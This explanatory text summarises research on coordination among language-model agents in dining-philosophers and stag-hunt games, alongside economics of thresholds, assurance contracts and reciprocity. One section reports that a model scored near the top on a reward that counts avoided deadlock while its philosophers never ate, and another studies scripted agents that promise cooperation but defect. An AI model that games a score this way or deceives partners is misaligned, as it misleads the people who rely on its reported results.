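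The count of deadlocks includes runs that reached the time limit before the philosophers had eaten enough, even if the circular wait that Dijkstra described never formed. This explains why Claude Opus 4.5 did no better when the agents took turns. In its failed turn-taking runs, the agents spent about 36% of their moves waiting, and no philosopher ever held two forks. These runs stalled because the agents hesitated, not because of a circular wait.

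Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to help Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that failed most often, with all agents still acting at once.

| Change | Runs that deadlocked | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |
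| Instruction to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| Instruction on which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

One round of messages made no detectable difference. Each agent learns what the others intend, but if they all change their plans in the same way, they collide again. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest that three rounds gave the agents time to settle on different roles. The agents' moves matched their stated plans 76% of the time. Three rounds also needed four to five times as many calls to the model. A sentence or two about which fork to take first needed no extra calls and produced more meals, though the meals were shared less evenly.

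Most of these changes had only 20 runs each, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. Under identical rules, GPT-5.2 deadlocked much less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the difference is too large to be chance. Hasan and BusiReddyGari's conclusion that the rules of interaction, not a model's ability, determine whether it deadlocks is therefore too strong. They also tried most of the changes only on Gemini.

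None of these failures involved distrust. The agents shared a goal and none could gain by cheating, so talking was enough to solve the problem.

### A high score without a meal

A system that never does anything also never deadlocks. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, show how a score can hide this. They gave each run a score of

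1.0 × (no deadlock) + 0.5 × (meals) − 0.3 × (inequality) − 0.1 × (idling).

The first term is 1 if the run avoids deadlock and 0 if it doesn't. Meals are measured as a share of the total if every philosopher ate in every round, inequality is the variance in meals between philosophers, and idling is the share of moves that are "think" actions. A group that avoids deadlock but eats nothing can score 1.0 if it never uses "think".

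In these tests, five philosophers took turns in random order for five rounds. Each model had 30 runs.

| Model | Average score | Runs that deadlocked | Average meals per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.866 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.848 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.827 | 17% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.676 | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.454 | 53% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.128 | 87% | 0.5 |
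| Qwen3-14B, trained on this score | 0.092 | 90% | 0.2 |

Mistral-Small scored almost as well as the best models even though none of its philosophers ate, and it had the highest score with ten or fifteen philosophers. Training Qwen3-14B to raise its score did not improve its coordination, though a single training run is weak evidence about the method in general. The deadlock rates are not comparable with those in DPBench, because this test counts only circular waits and uses a different procedure and time limit.

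A company that judged its safety nets only by the frauds they prevented would likewise give top marks to refusing every customer.

### Who joins first?

Each agent in a crowd may be willing to join a project once enough others have. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much the result can depend on a single person. Suppose the first of ten agents will join without waiting for anyone, the second will join once one other has, and so on up to the tenth, who will join once nine others have. After the first joins, the second will too, then the others in turn until all ten have joined.

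Now suppose the first agent also wants to see one other agent join first. Then nobody joins, although the average number of others an agent requires has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. If instead the first agent is willing to join alone but the second wants to see two others join, only the first joins. The original group produces ten participants, while these two almost identical groups produce none and one. An observer who sees nobody join therefore can't conclude that few people want the project.

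A single volunteer can free a deadlocked group, but volunteering may lose money on average. Suppose ten neighbours want a well that costs $100 and is worth $11 to each of them. Each has to pay $10, and they lose the money if they don't raise the full amount. After the volunteer pays, the other nine have to follow in turn. Each waits until everyone before them has paid, so if one drops out, the rest stop as well. If each is 99% likely to pay when their turn comes, the probability that all nine pay is 0.99⁹, or 91.4%, and the volunteer expects to gain about 5 cents. At 98%, the probability falls to 83% and the volunteer loses money on average. The last neighbour to pay doesn't face this risk, because the other nine have already paid.

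### Pledges that count only if enough people make them

An assurance contract removes the risk that a neighbour pays for a well that never gets built. Each neighbour pledges $10, and the organiser collects the money only if the pledges reach $100. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use this arrangement.

The neighbours may still do nothing. Someone who expects at least one other neighbour to stay out gains nothing by pledging, so even a little trouble is a reason not to. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed adding a refund bonus, which the organiser pays to everyone who pledged if the campaign fails. For example, an organiser who asks each neighbour for $10.50 might offer a bonus of 50 cents.

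| One neighbour's choice | All nine others pledge | At least one other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge $10 under an ordinary assurance contract | +$1.00 | $0 |
| Pledge $10.50 with a refund bonus | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Do not pledge | $0 | $0 |

With the bonus, each neighbour does better by pledging, whatever the others do. All ten should therefore pledge. If they do, the well gets built and the organiser makes $5 without paying any bonuses.

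The organiser takes over the risk. If nine neighbours pledge and one refuses, the bonuses cost $4.50, so the offer is worthwhile only if the organiser thinks success is at least 47% likely. The neighbours also have to believe the organiser can pay, which a deposit in escrow could ensure.

A large bonus can make failure attractive. With a bonus of $1 each, nine neighbours would collect $9 from a failed campaign, more than the $5 that all ten together would gain from the well, so they could pay the tenth not to pledge. People who don't want the well may also pledge for the bonus if they are nearly sure the campaign will fail. If nine pledges were enough, each neighbour would like to be the one who doesn't pledge and gets the water free.

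Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas tested refund bonuses in laboratory experiments published in 2021. They found that bonuses could raise the rate of successful campaigns by 50% or more. Offering them only to people who pledged early worked about as well as offering them to everyone, and cost less. Early bonuses directly reward people for going first, which members of a hesitant group are reluctant to do.

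Another solution is to collect everyone's conditions before anyone acts. In the deadlocked crowd of ten, no agent requires more than nine others, so all ten conditions are met if everybody joins. An organiser who knows this can enrol them all at once. Agents who watch one another and join one by one stop at the smallest group that nobody else is willing to join, which here has no members, whereas an organiser can look for the largest group whose members' conditions are all met.

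In 2022, Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Reischmann and Andis Sofianos published a conditional contribution mechanism for repeated projects that develops this idea. Each participant submits offers of the form "I will give *x* if the total reaches *y*", and so never has to pay if the total is too small. In their experiment, nearly all the outcomes where participants stopped changing their offers were efficient, meaning that nobody could have been better off without making someone else worse off. Contributions and earnings were also higher than when people simply chose how much to give. The mechanism can carry out all the offers together, unlike the conditional promises that locked, but it needs the power to collect what people have offered.

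### Why reciprocity weakens in larger groups

Without such a mechanism, members of a group might try reciprocity, contributing only if the others did so last time. In 1988 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson modelled how this behaviour could spread in groups of different sizes, and found that the conditions for it to spread became extremely restrictive as groups grew.

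For example, suppose each member of a group can put $1 every round into a pool that grows by half and is shared equally. A strict reciprocator contributes in the first round and then continues only while everyone else does. Half the population are strict reciprocators, groups form at random, and each member has a 1% chance of failing to contribute by mistake in any round. The second column below ignores mistakes and assumes every member is a strict reciprocator.

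| Members | Continuation probability needed | Chance that a reciprocator's partners are all reciprocators | Chance of a round without mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 98% |
| 5 | 58% | 6% | 95% |
| 10 | 63% | 0.2% | 90% |
| 20 | 65% | 0.0002% | 82% |

Reciprocators in large groups are almost never grouped only with other reciprocators, so their strategy earns them nothing and has little chance to spread. Even when they are, someone soon makes a mistake and everyone stops contributing. Patience isn't the main obstacle, because the continuation probability rises quickly at first but never exceeds 67%.

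More tolerant reciprocators could keep contributing despite one or two defectors. Their cooperation would survive more mistakes, but each member would then be tempted to become one of the tolerated defectors. Two traders don't have this problem, because a trader who withholds cooperation hurts only the partner who cheated, whereas a group member who stops contributing to a common pool also hurts those who did nothing wrong. Penalties aimed at the individual, such as exclusion from the group, avoid hurting the other members if they can tell who defected.

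### False promises in a stag hunt

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four language-model agents play a stag hunt for five rounds and cannot exclude one another. Each agent first broadcasts a single non-binding word, then chooses stag or hare. If all four choose stag, each gets 10 points. Otherwise, those who chose stag get nothing. Choosing hare always earns 3 points.

An agent should therefore hunt stag only if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will too. If the others decide independently, it has to be about 67% confident that each of them will hunt stag. With a single partner and the same payoffs, 30% would be enough.

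In some trials, a script replaced one or two of the models. The scripted agents always broadcast "stag" but hunted hare. In another version, one scripted agent always broadcast "stag" but hunted hare only half the time. The table shows how often the remaining agents hunted stag, over 20 trials per row. The models in these trials were Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.

| Scripted agents | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Rounds in which all four hunted stag |
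|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% | 77% |
| One that always defects | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% | 0% |
| Two that always defect | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| One that defects half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% | 12% |

The two zeros in the last column follow from the rules, because a single hare hunter makes the stag hunt fail. The other agents' written reasoning shows that they noticed the broken promise by the next round, but many kept hunting stag. With one constant defector, they averaged 1.5 points per round, half of what they could have earned by hunting hare.

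DeepSeek and Mixtral switched to hare for good in every trial where they faced the constant defector, while Qwen did so in 2 of 15 trials and Llama in 3 of 13. The models that switched earned 2.42 points per round, and those that kept hunting stag earned 0.45. El Mir and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax" on cooperative models, though they can't say whether training, size or something else caused the difference. GPT-4o, which they tested in other groups, sometimes hunted hare in the first round, before anyone had broken a promise.

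Giving up on stag was the right response to an agent that always defected, but it lowered the honest agents' scores when the scripted agent defected only half the time. If the three honest agents had kept hunting stag, they would have succeeded in about half the rounds and averaged 5 points, but they averaged 2.37, less than a hare was worth. For stag to be the better choice, each of them had to be at least 77% sure that each of the other two would hunt it. Only 62% of their choices were stag in the second round, and only about half in later rounds, so the scripted agent's defections had also made the honest agents too unreliable for one another.

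El Mir and colleagues also ran games with no scripted defectors in which they limited whose messages each agent could see. When they told agents that they could see only their two neighbours' messages, all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When they hid the same messages without saying so, all four did so in every round. They conclude that agents cooperate less when they know something is hidden from them.

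The wording may explain much of the difference. In the version that disclosed the limits, agents were also asked to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The version that didn't mention the limits also left out those questions and the number of players. Even when every agent could see every message, the cooperation rate was 70% with the first wording and 100% with the second, so hidden messages can't be the whole explanation.
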